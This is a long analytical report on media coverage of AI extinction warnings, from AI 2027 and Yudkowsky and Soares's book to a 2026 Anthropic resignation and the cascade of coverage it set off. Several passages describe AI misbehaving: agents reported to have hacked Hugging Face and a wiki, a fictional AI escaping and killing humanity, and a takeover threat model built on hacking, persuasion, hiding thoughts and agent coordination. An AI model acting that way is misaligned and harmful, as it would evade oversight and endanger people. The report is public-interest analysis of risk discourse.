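Other critics did challenge the forecast, and the forecasters responded by taking bets. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a round-up of reactions, describes one between Kokotajlo and Jan Kulveit, an AI-safety researcher. If the scenario turns out by April 2028 to be as accurate as Kokotajlo's 2021 post, Kulveit pays $800, and if not he receives $100. Kulveit would need to be almost 90% sure of winning for those terms to be worth accepting. The colleague who wrote the round-up thought Kokotajlo was practically giving him the money. Another critic bet $100 at even odds that AI would not become a "superhuman coder" by the end of 2028.

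Much of the public discussion was about the year in the title, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues had chosen. Kokotajlo, who later revised his dates, has made the fair point that 2027 was only a central estimate and never the certainty that many people assumed (eWeek, *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*).

### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Yudkowsky and Soares published their book on 16 September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, every person on Earth will die, and they say they are not exaggerating for effect. They wrote it for "key decision-makers and regular people". Most chapters begin with a parable, and the middle of the book is a story about an AI called Sable, which escapes its makers and wipes out humanity with an engineered disease.

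The book reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, and interviews with the authors drew millions of views, according to a fundraising appeal by MIRI (2025). The New Yorker and the Guardian both included it among the best books of the year, and Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy at a congressional hearing in January 2026. MIRI (2026) wrote in its March newsletter that without its supporters' help "we might never have gotten on" the bestseller list, so the ranking partly reflects how well the movement mobilised its own members. MIRI spent far more on producing and promoting the book than it earned from it.

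MIRI described journalists' reactions as "often polarized". They were, but the reviewers were also judging different things.

Nearly all the reviewers commented on the book's style. James Ball (2025), in *The end is nigh*, a review for the Spectator, wrote that the parables had the verve of "a school play about road safety". One parable, about alien birds who care how many stones are in a nest, is meant to show that a mind can have values quite unlike ours. Grace Byron of the Washington Post, whose review was excerpted in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?*, thought some of the parables read like gibberish. But Ian Leslie called the book "a lot of fun" in the Observer, and Anjana Ahuja called it "surprisingly readable" in the Guardian.

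Reviewers who shared the authors' worries were no less critical of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Transformer's *Book Review* described it as a necessary wake-up call that was "such a chore to read". Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a review for the effective-altruist magazine Asterisk, found it less coherent than the authors' earlier writing. Another reader had hoped for a clear account of how AI systems work and why attempts to make them safe would fail, but complained in *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the book was vague and its argument abstract.

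Ball noticed that in one parable after another, sceptics scoff at a wiser and more alarmed character shortly before dying horribly. Telling the story this way assumes the alarmed character is right, which is what the authors need to prove. The parables are bad, but that doesn't make the conclusion false.

Other reviewers judged the authors, particularly Yudkowsky, although MIRI had wanted a different public face. In the New York Times, Stephen Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual. In *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, a New Statesman essay, Watkins (2025) called Yudkowsky "not a serious person". He discussed Yudkowsky's schooling, his Harry Potter fan fiction, his rich admirers and the death of his younger brother, and concluded that the book was really about the fear of death. He did not refute the authors' claim, and wrote, "I can't tell you if AI will one day kill us all".

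Adam Becker's review in the Atlantic was just as hostile, but he considered Yudkowsky and Soares earnest and "just wrong" rather than grifters. The headline called them useful idiots, implying that their warning was sincere but false, and that it helped the companies. Arc's reviewer disliked their hopes of transcending human biology but thought it unwise to dismiss the pair. The Argument's reviewer, in *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, refused to discuss the authors or the cultural moment at length, saying that the only important question about such a book was whether it was correct.

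Ball's main objection does address the argument. He thought the authors explained well how current models work and why nobody fully understands them, and then showed how easily a far more advanced AI could kill us. But he thought they left out the steps in between, namely how anyone would get to such an AI, why every safeguard would fail and why people would necessarily die. He is too harsh on the last point, because the authors do give reasons, though readers may find them unconvincing. According to Byron's review, they argue that a superintelligence would have other uses for our atoms, and that we would have nothing to trade with it and would not make good pets.

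Yudkowsky and Soares also have a reply to people who want to know exactly how the machine would win. A person who plays chess against the program Stockfish can be certain of losing without being able to predict a single move. This is a good answer to a demand for details, but it does not establish that a superintelligence would be playing against us. For that they rely on the claim that companies grow AI systems rather than design them piece by piece. Training rewards a system for performing well, and a system that pursues goals will often perform better, but nobody can choose which goals it ends up with. Their argument therefore depends on their judgment that those goals are extremely unlikely to suit humanity.

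Several reviewers asked for evidence. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* called the case a "daisy chain of thought experiments". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, objected that nothing could prove the authors wrong. All three work at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate human labour, and they begin by saying that their critics expect their work to destroy the world. They have an obvious interest in the answer, but Heidy Khlaaf, who does not, makes the same objection. MIRI's communications manager had more or less replied in its 2024 strategy, writing that the most worrying capabilities cannot really be demonstrated, because by the time they can be, it will be too late. That may well be true, but it gives doubtful readers nothing to check, and the authors are asking them to support closing down an industry.

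Tom Whipple, the science editor of the Times, found the claims in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* credible, hoped they were wrong and could see no way out. A reviewer for BJGP Life, a website for British family doctors, also found the book's case persuasive. Gary Marcus, in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, placed the truth somewhere between Marche's comparison and Max Tegmark's verdict that it was the most important book of the decade. Steven Levy of Wired had a gut feeling that the book's scenarios were too bizarre to be true, but could not be sure.

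The reviewers disagreed about what policy the authors wanted. Byron called their instructions vague. Ball thought they were all too definite, because the book asks nuclear powers to monitor all AI research and attack any country that continues it. He thought this might start a nuclear war and cause the destruction the book wants to prevent. Watkins believed that the authors had dropped the "nuclear strikes on data centres" for a mass audience. Yudkowsky's article in Time had proposed air strikes, not nuclear strikes, and Ball found the threat of force still in the book. Danyl McLauchlan's *Book of the Day* review in the New Zealand Listener described a worldwide moratorium as unlikely.

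MIRI has answered the complaint about vagueness with a draft treaty, published alongside the book, and its staff have since written about how governments could track AI chips and check that nobody was using them for large training runs. With inspections, China and the United States would not have to rely on trust, as Ball supposed they would, but his fear of what happens when an inspector finds a violation would remain. Even if he is right that the treaty would be a disaster, that does not show that superintelligence is safe, and humanity would be in more trouble than the book claims.

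### "The AI Doc"

The movement worked hard to bring cinema audiences to "The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist", a documentary it did not make. Two MIRI employees gave interviews for the film, but the institute had no part in producing it. The directors, Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, released it in American cinemas in late March 2026. In the film, Roher is expecting his first child and wants to know whether AI will prevent the child from growing up. He asks people for a plain definition of AI, becomes frightened, and then looks for someone to reassure him. The film is meant for people as new to the subject as he was. Its title combines "apocalypse" and "optimist", and it leaves open whether AI will bring catastrophe or something close to utopia.

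MIRI nevertheless ranked it alongside its own book. In the March newsletter it asked supporters to buy tickets for the opening weekend, bring friends or hire a whole cinema, and said it might help financially. The film-makers later told MIRI that they had sold around 80,000 tickets in ten days, more than a typical documentary sells in its entire run. MIRI reported the figure in *Announcing* (2026) and admitted that the film "certainly hasn't reached a critical mass". Nobody has said how many of the tickets went to people who were already worried. The film is now on the streaming service Peacock, where it might reach a different audience.

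Zvi Mowshowitz called *The AI Doc* "a brilliant piece of work" in TheZvi's *Movie Review*. He thought it worked because Roher's fear was real, though he also thought the optimists had fooled Roher somewhat. The film critics were less enthusiastic. Book and Film Globe's *‘The A.I. Doc’ Explores the Perils and the Promise of AI* gave it four stars out of five and called it a "delightful, if cloying" version of the current hysteria. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* found more anxiety than technical rigour, and recommended a book by the journalist Karen Hao, an interviewee, to people who wanted to learn something. Sarah Vincent, in *The AI Doc*, lost interest before the forty-minute mark but still passed it "by the skin of their teeth" because it did what its directors intended.

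These reviewers mostly judged the film as a film. The critic at Nonfics wrote in *The AI Doc* that it was not really about AI, but about how to make documentaries on worrying subjects. The film contained little argument to refute, and reviewers had more to say about the people interviewed. Roher spoke to Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Yoshua Bengio, and also to Emily Bender, a critic of the industry. The cartoonist Jason Chatfield (2026) objected in *Apocaloptimism & Why We Should Probably Stop Letting Billionaires Grade Their Own Homework* to company heads assessing their own products. Rob DiCristino (2026) admitted in *The AI Doc* that he did not know who most of the experts were, apart from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Chatfield's objection depends on knowing who the speakers are and what they own, and a viewer in DiCristino's position has to rely on the directors for that information.

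### Whether bluntness works

The movement has argued for years over how frightening it should sound. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Yudkowsky and Soares, Alexander wrote that the incrementalists want to be moderate and cautious so that they can keep working with universities, companies and governments. MIRI believes that the public is sick of carefully tested messages and might rise up against AI if somebody put the case plainly. Both sides say what they believe, but he noted that each also happens to think its own message is better publicity.

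Some of the doubters worked at MIRI. Lisa Thiergart added a dissent to the 2024 strategy update, arguing that the institute was better at research than at publicity. She wanted it to bring technical evidence to government scientists and to decision-makers at the laboratories. She thought they needed that evidence more than the public needed philosophical arguments. A commenter on the same update feared that MIRI would lose credibility if it told everybody that making AI safe was desperately hard and researchers then appeared to make progress. Even if the progress was illusory, most people would not be able to tell, and they would stop listening to MIRI about anything else. Another commenter accepted that risk, arguing that MIRI should say what it believed and that people ought to trust it less if it was wrong.

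The disagreement is also about how likely extinction is. Another sympathetic *Book Review* agreed with the book's title, except that it would have put "probably" before "dies". That qualification can change which policies make sense. A treaty backed by military force may be worth a considerable risk of war if death is virtually certain, but that risk weighs much more heavily if the chance of death is about one in ten, as some worried people inside the laboratories estimate. Incrementalists who ask for less may therefore be asking for what they think is right, rather than softening their demands.

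The reviews partly support each side's theory. The blunt title got the book into newspapers that had ignored most of what its authors had written in the previous twenty years, and even Marche and Becker spread the claim by attacking it. But the book's certainty put off readers like Marcus and Levy, who were willing to worry. Reviewers inside the movement mostly objected that the book was hard to follow, which is a complaint about clarity rather than bluntness and doesn't fit either theory very well.

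MIRI has become more flexible about how it gets people to listen, though it has not softened its message. In 2026 it started AI StopWatch, a daily news service that also covers jobs, robots and privacy, hoping that people who come for those subjects will become more open to its warnings about extinction. By then its communications team had grown from five people to thirteen. It is unclear whether any of this changes minds. In 2024 the institute had found it difficult to measure which channels worked, and at the end of 2025 it told donors that it still needed to find someone to measure this.

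## The resignation of September 2026 and the coverage that followed

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, posted a resignation notice on X from a bench in a San Francisco park. He had worked at Anthropic for four months and was little known outside the industry. His notice spread further than any other warning that year, although MIRI had worked for years to reach the public. Within two days, two American senators, a Pentagon official and the singer Sheryl Crow had responded publicly.

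### The months before

The lull that the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy described in March 2026 had exceptions. In February 2026, several prominent people left AI companies within one week. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, posted a two-page letter with footnotes, in which he warned that "the world is in peril" and said he planned to study poetry. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because it was putting advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained her reasons in the New York Times. Two co-founders of Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, also left, with friendly farewells.

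Tech Brew's *One exit after another* treated these departures as a pattern of safety staff leaving over ethical concerns. That fits Sharma, though Sharma's worries about "interconnected crises" went beyond AI. Hitzig objected to advertising, and the co-founders made no complaint. None of the four explicitly warned of extinction when they left. Tech Brew's writer doubted that anyone would slow the industry down, least of all "employees who gesture vaguely at existential concerns on X".

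One warning that did go viral around that time was "Something Big Is Happening" by the entrepreneur Matt Shumer, which began by asking readers to think back to February 2020, just before the pandemic. A New York Times essay, which the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 carried as *Gândirea apocaliptică*, groups Shumer and Coxon with a long series of recent panics, including those over Covid and the climate.

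A summer of security incidents followed. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, Anthropic made a similar announcement, and the two came about a week apart. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, called it a "cockroach summer" because each incident suggested there were more to find. He counted four break-ins by Anthropic's agents and one by Meta's. In early September, OpenAI admitted that its agents had also hacked a German wiki.

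In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Later reports put the number at 1,300 and then 1,400, presumably as more people signed. According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, the signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. They thought society might need more time to develop safeguards, and that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone.

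### The first three days

Coxon gave the story to the Wall Street Journal before he posted. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* relayed the newspaper's exclusive in Greek. According to the exclusive, Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in the year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. He found its efforts sincere, but he had come to think that no company could responsibly build AI that surpassed people unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down. He said things might already be out of control by the end of 2027.

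In a blunter post on X, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff did understand them but were "locked in a race to get there first". The line that spread was his claim that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade.

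This was a claim about what his colleagues believed, so they could confirm it. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, did so that night. He put the chance of extinction within a decade at greater than 10 percent, and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Samuel Marks, another of Anthropic's safety leads, added that more senior employees were generally more worried. A third colleague, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". At OpenAI, Marcus Williams, who oversees the monitoring of its agents, put the risk of extinction in the next few years at 70 percent if there was neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. These replies are good evidence that the fear was real and fairly common inside the laboratories, but much weaker evidence that it was justified.

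Coverage of the resignation included replies from the start. Early the next morning, Stanciuc (2026), *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported it alongside Hubinger's answer. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) called such warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but said members of Congress in particular should know what the builders of AI were afraid of. Its writers had spent months talking to dozens of people at the companies, who seemed increasingly spooked and could see models that the public could not.

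The estimates were old. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) noted that Geoffrey Hinton had put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and that Musk had put the risk as high as 20%. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. But millions of people were hearing for the first time that researchers talked like this. Axios compared it to Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

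Television covered the resignation immediately. On 9 September, PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) discussed it with the Wall Street Journal's Amrith Ramkumar. That evening Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", and the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Prospect took her reply as a sign of how poorly equipped journalists are to question scientists. The next day, The Megyn Kelly Show's *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path to How Artificial Intelligence Could Wipe Out Human Race* (2026) featured what it billed as Coxon's first long-form interview.

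Coxon also appeared with Bret Baier on Fox and with Ari Melber on MS NOW, where he said it could be lights out for humanity. The Fox News column that Formosa Deportiva reposted called him an expert in soundbites and quoted him asking viewers to imagine a million drones suddenly switching on around the world. He did less well when Natalie Kitroeff of the New York Times podcast The Daily asked how exactly AI would wipe people out. He answered that "the concrete scenario is actually a tough question" before suggesting that a future Claude might hack a military drone. Zuckerman (2026), in *Public Media vs. P(dystopia)*, was struck that Coxon found the question so hard when he was so worried.

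Politicians took sides within 48 hours, but not along party lines. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, who was already working on a bill to pause AI development, arranged a briefing for senators. In Britain a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence. According to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, wanted Anthropic's share sale stopped until somebody had investigated the claims. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, warned against getting caught up in a "doom loop" and described the post as everyone's fears gathered into one well-written tweet. Trump told reporters that his only concern about AI was that America might lose the lead to China.

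### TIME's cover and the first critics

Within a week Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for a slowdown. He told CNN's Anderson Cooper that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, though he thought the chance of things going wrong was not that high.

On Tuesday 15 September, TIME unveiled a cover designed to look like a chatbot conversation in which the user asks the chatbot how dangerous it is. Months earlier, the magazine had named the "architects of AI" its Person of the Year. The cover story, "The AI Tipping Point", used Coxon's resignation as a starting point, and La Unión's *¿Qué tan peligrosa eres?* repeats TIME's report that the reaction was far bigger than he had expected. Mint's *Time Magazine's ‘AI Tipping Point’ cover sparks debate online* collected complaints from X, where one user called the coverage a "psyop" and another told the magazine to find new material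 because it had run a doomer cover three years before. A day later, Bolt (2026), in *The Anti-AI Movement Just Got a TIME Cover*, accused TIME of hiding funding ties from its readers.

By then journalists had been criticising the coverage for nearly a week. On 10 September, Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon had produced no emails, screenshots or examples, and had not said what anyone should do. She quoted Ian Krietzberg of Puck, who said Coxon was not really blowing the whistle, because everything he had revealed was already public. Forlini still thought the post worthwhile, partly because Coxon had given up his Anthropic shares and partly because it might make it easier for others to speak.

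The Daily Wire's *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria* was harsher and also criticized the newspapers. It objected that the Wall Street Journal waited until the tenth paragraph to mention how briefly Coxon had worked at Anthropic. That is a fair criticism of the order of the facts, although he had spent three years in the industry. By 11 September Gary Marcus had also written a rebuke, reprinted by Science and Culture Today, that began "No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030."

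These complaints were mostly about Coxon or individual stories. In the second half of the month, media critics turned to the coverage as a whole. On 18 September the public-radio programme On the Media broadcast WNYC's *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*, in which Joshua Rothman of The New Yorker discussed how some accounts of AI exaggerate its power and others minimise it. Four days later, Linehan asked in the Irish Times whom readers should believe.

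Bode (2026), the angriest of the critics, wrote in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* that the press had spent weeks telling the public that software had reached human-level awareness and was about to kill everybody. Some of the coverage was breathless, but the main reports did not make those claims. Axios reported on the first day that nobody was calling AI an imminent threat of that kind, and that the fear was about what it might become once it could improve itself.

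### How far the post travelled

In the Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compared the reach of Coxon's resignation with that of two earlier ones from the same companies.

| Who left | When | What he wrote | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
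| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | "the world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | The companies are "gambling with our lives" | Over 100 million within days |

On these figures, Coxon's post had at least 16 times as many views as Leike's and about a hundred times as many as Sharma's. Harding, in *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits*, reported that it had 86 million views by Wednesday morning, and TIME reported 153 million within 36 hours. Kiến Thức's *Cựu chuyên gia Anthropic cảnh báo rủi ro AI trước năm 2030* put the total at about 171 million in just under a week. If these counts are comparable, roughly half of the week's views came by the first morning, and only about a tenth came after the first day and a half.

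Views are a weak measure of attention. X counts a view when a post appears on a user's screen, even if the user doesn't read it, and can count the same person several times. Lichtenberg nevertheless treats views as accounts when he writes of "over 100 million accounts", and The Next Web, citing Wired, treats them as people. Views also don't show that anybody believed the post, since people who shared it to mock it added to the total. They also exclude attention outside X. Hinton's departure from Google in 2023 became known through the New York Times, so there is no comparable figure for it. Lichtenberg's list of earlier warnings also omits the extinction statement of May 2023. Still, the way X counts views doesn't explain such a large gap between posts on the same site.

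### Why this one

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had turned against the industry for other reasons. When Hinton resigned, nobody was campaigning against data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects worth about $130 billion. Pollsters found that public opinion shifted against data centres in February and March, around the time Sharma left. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed data centres, moved to pause or restrict them.

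This accounts well for how quickly politicians reacted, since their voters were already angry with the same companies. It explains less well why the post itself spread. A person who objects to a data centre because of her electricity bill has no special reason to think AI will kill her. The public was also hostile to data centres when the July letter appeared, yet the letter drew much less attention, even though it had far more signatories and more senior ones.

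The security incidents fit the timing better, because they fell between Sharma's resignation and Coxon's. Forlini and her editor thought the Hugging Face break-in had given people a tangible example of AI going wrong, an act that would be a crime if a person did it. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which smouldered among people already interested in AI and then went out. He says the ground was dried by the break-in and by OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem in mathematics. The mathematical result may have come too late to have much effect, since Nolan reports that OpenAI was briefing journalists on a mathematical breakthrough the day Coxon posted.

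Lambert's other explanation is that fear sells, because it is the simplest story and people cannot look away from it. This doesn't explain the timing well, since Yudkowsky's article in Time was already very frightening in 2023. Fear is more useful for explaining why Coxon got more attention than the July letter, which came from much the same people in the same summer. The letter's phrase "deliberately pacing" development was suited to officials, whereas readers needed no explanation of Coxon's "kill us all by the end of the decade" and could relate the date to their own children's ages.

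The July letter probably still helped him. It had put hundreds of his colleagues on record as wanting the option of a slowdown, so nobody could easily dismiss him as one unhappy employee. Hubinger's reply helped more. Readers had seen researchers resign with dark warnings before, and a company could let such a story fade by saying nothing. This time a senior current employee agreed within hours, in plain words and with a number. People took his reply for either a dreadful gaffe or calculated fear marketing, Axios reported, and both theories gave them a reason to keep talking about it.

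Some people saw signs of a campaign. The post came out on the same day as an exclusive in the Wall Street Journal and an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo on Joe Rogan's podcast. Lambert suspects that Coxon also told AI-safety groups in advance and asked them to share it, which he considers normal practice. He calls the episode "opportunistic media coordination" and thinks nobody involved expected it to go so far. He offers no evidence for the advance messages, but he has little motive to protect Coxon, since he considers the chance of human extinction too low to be worth discussing and thinks the episode was bad for AI. Such planning can secure a prominent article on the first day, but not 150 million views, which researchers with publicists don't routinely get.

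### How a cascade works

Lichtenberg also considers a less flattering possibility, which the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. It begins with a vivid claim that most people cannot check. They judge how likely it is partly by how easily it comes to mind, so it seems a little more plausible each time they meet it, and some of them repeat it. Others then hear it from more people and assume that so many people must have good reason to believe it. Editors notice the interest and commission more stories, which make the claim come to mind still more easily and lead more people to believe and repeat it.

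This process does not depend on whether the claim is true. A related idea, the information cascade, makes it possible to quantify this. In a hypothetical example, newspaper editors decide one after another whether an extinction warning is serious enough for the front page. Each has a private hunch that is right six times out of ten, and can see what the earlier editors decided but not what their hunches were.

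The first two editors each have a hunch that the danger is real, and they run the story. The third has a hunch that it is imaginary, but he infers that the first two had the opposite hunch, and two hunches outweigh one, so he runs the story too. The fourth editor knows that the third would have run it whatever he privately thought, so she learns nothing from his decision and is in the same position as he was. She and every editor after her run the story whatever their own hunches.

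If the danger is real, the first two editors will both have the right hunch 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). If it is imaginary, they will both have the wrong one 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). Either way, a hundred front pages follow. A reader who sees them all has learned only what two people thought, so she should multiply her odds that the danger is real by 0.36 ÷ 0.16, or 2.25, the same as if she had seen only the first two.

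For some outlets in September, the size of the reaction to Coxon's post became a reason to cover it. Report after report gave the number of views, and the coverage brought more. The Fox columnist wrote that television had rushed Coxon on air because the response to his post was so loud. Axios could not check the warnings it ran, and ran them because of who was giving them.

The researchers who backed Coxon answered before most of the crowd and were reporting their own opinions, so they were not following it in this way. But opinions can also cascade inside a company. Lambert says that people at the laboratories, particularly Anthropic, work with "a religious energy", and thinks that living among colleagues who find extreme views normal distorts their judgment. If so, ten worried employees at one laboratory provide less evidence than ten independent witnesses would, but still more than one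 would, unless all ten simply took their opinion from somebody else.

A cascade can explain how a post goes from ten million views to 150 million, but not why this post did. On this account, part of the reason was luck, such as which large accounts happened to share it first. As Lichtenberg says, a cascade starts more easily when the audience is already uneasy, so the explanations work together. Most likely, the summer's incidents had made the warning believable, Hubinger's reply made it hard to ignore, and repetition spread it further. With only one such success, nobody can say how much each contributed.

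### October to December

The subject stayed in the news after Coxon's media tour ended. At the start of October, TIME published an essay by Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, who put the chance that superintelligent AI would kill everyone at roughly 50%. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Irving thought an AI would need only four skills to do this: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts and coordinating with other agents. He thought companies were already training for something close to all of them. This came closer to answering Kitroeff's question than Coxon had, though the list of abilities doesn't explain how anybody would die.

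By then, critics were proposing other things to worry about. At a conference on media and democracy in Montreal in October, Marcus suggested that people think less about P(doom) and more about "P(dystopia)", in particular the risk of governments using AI surveillance to stay in power. Zuckerman, who helped organise the conference, found that future much easier to describe than extinction.

On 5 November METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, published a report on Anthropic. Four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI models were helping. To people who fear recursive self-improvement, this mattered more than any resignation. The movement's alarm was still rising, and Kokotajlo wrote that he was "scared, sad, and angry". But Mother Jones' *The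 AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) noted that the report appeared while the news was full of the midterm elections.

On 19 November, the first day of trading in Anthropic's shares, Coxon spoke outside the company's headquarters to protesters who wanted a ban on AI that builds AI. In an interview with the news agency AFP, published by Boursorama as *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026), he said that controlling AI had become a political problem rather than a technical one. He had given up safety research himself because he thought there was too little time. He also advised ordinary users to keep using chatbots, which he considered useful.

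Without a week-by-week count of stories, it is impossible to say how far coverage had fallen by December, but its focus had changed. In September the warning itself was the news, while in November it usually appeared in stories about something else, such as a technical report or a share sale. Extinction may have become a routine part of AI coverage, or the story may have been fading as it had before. The 2023 wave lasted from the pause letter in March to the Bletchley Park summit in November before people stopped talking about it. At the beginning of December 2026, Coxon's post was less than three months old, so it was too early to tell.

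## The case for believing the warnings are meant as warnings

TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes a passage from Coxon's post that contains much of the case for taking the warnings at face value. "This is not a marketing stunt," Coxon wrote. He said that many executives and senior researchers toned down what they told the press "to sound sensible", and that he heard the same people express fear in private.

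### Why the fear looks genuine

Many of the people issuing warnings have no AI company to promote. Hinton left Google before he spoke out, Russell and Bengio are university professors, and Yudkowsky wants to shut down the whole industry. Anyone who thinks the warnings are a sales pitch has to explain why these people make much the same claim as the companies' staff.

A former member who now opposes the movement also gives evidence of its sincerity. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) objects to journalists giving the movement's members a platform. But Torres belonged to it from 2009 to 2019, knew Daniel Kokotajlo as a graduate student, and presents its doctrines as things Torres believed at the time. This is only one person's testimony, but Torres has no wish to flatter the movement.

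The worry is also older than the companies. Yudkowsky's institute was focused on the dangers of AI by 2005, ten years before OpenAI existed. Amodei was working on AI's risks in 2016, well before he co-founded Anthropic. That same year, Altman told The New Yorker that he was preparing for several possible disasters, including an attack by AI, and had guns, gold, gas masks and a patch of land in California he could fly to (quoted in Smith, 2026, *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*). ChatGPT was six years away, so he had no chatbot to advertise. This history makes it very unlikely that a marketing department invented the fear, though a company could still use it for marketing.

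Coxon said insiders sound more frightened in private than in public, the opposite of what one would expect if the warnings were hype. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, made a similar point in 2023 when he called the extinction statement a "coming out" for some industry leaders, because many people had been voicing such concerns privately. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reported his remark alongside critics who called the statement self-serving. Outsiders cannot check Coxon's account of what people say in private, but his colleagues could, and those who answered him that night agreed with him. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* reported that the company declined to comment. It also quoted the computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI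 and was shocked by the posts, but thought some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" before the two companies' share sales.

The last argument for sincerity is that the worried people want pauses, outside inspectors and international limits, all of which would slow down the companies' own products. IFP, a think tank, noted that the employees who signed the July letter wanted any pacing to be coordinated internationally. Samuel Marks attached the letter to his own warning in September, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could "Kill All Humans"*. These requests are good evidence that employees who want their own employer to slow down mean what they say, and even better evidence for people who want a ban. They are weaker evidence for chief executives, because a limit on every company would hurt the leading company much less than one it adopted alone.

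### What Hubinger, Marks, Hinton and Amodei claim

Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade referred to superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which he said was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. He did not claim that extinction was likely, and he believed Anthropic was trying its best.

Hubinger also didn't say it would happen by 2030, which shortens his forecast by six years. Coxon had said "the end of the decade", and journalists soon attached Hubinger's 10% to that deadline. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) asked why anyone should pay into a pension with those odds of dying before the next World Cup. Even *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), which complains that people treat the 10% as data, gave the deadline as 2030.

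Marks wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly within a few years. The quoted phrase covers futures in which people survive. Nolan reported him saying that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" and no reliable way to align a model. Marks also said that senior staff are more worried, based on his impression as an insider rather than a survey.

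Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable", meaning that a well-informed person could hold such a view. His support adds an eminent scientist's opinion but no new facts, because he was not reporting anything he had seen inside Anthropic.

The longest and most cautious statement is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published four days after Coxon's resignation. Amodei wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable, and he gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and he feared that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face, which had alarmed him. He thought that in six to twelve months a swarm of agents with similar faults but greater abilities could take over the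 entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. That would be far short of killing everyone, but he expected the possible damage to grow as AI improved.

He proposed three steps:

- Every frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators roughly the access that its own employees have. Anthropic would do this whatever its rivals did.
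- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development. They would need help from governments, because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that anyone complies.

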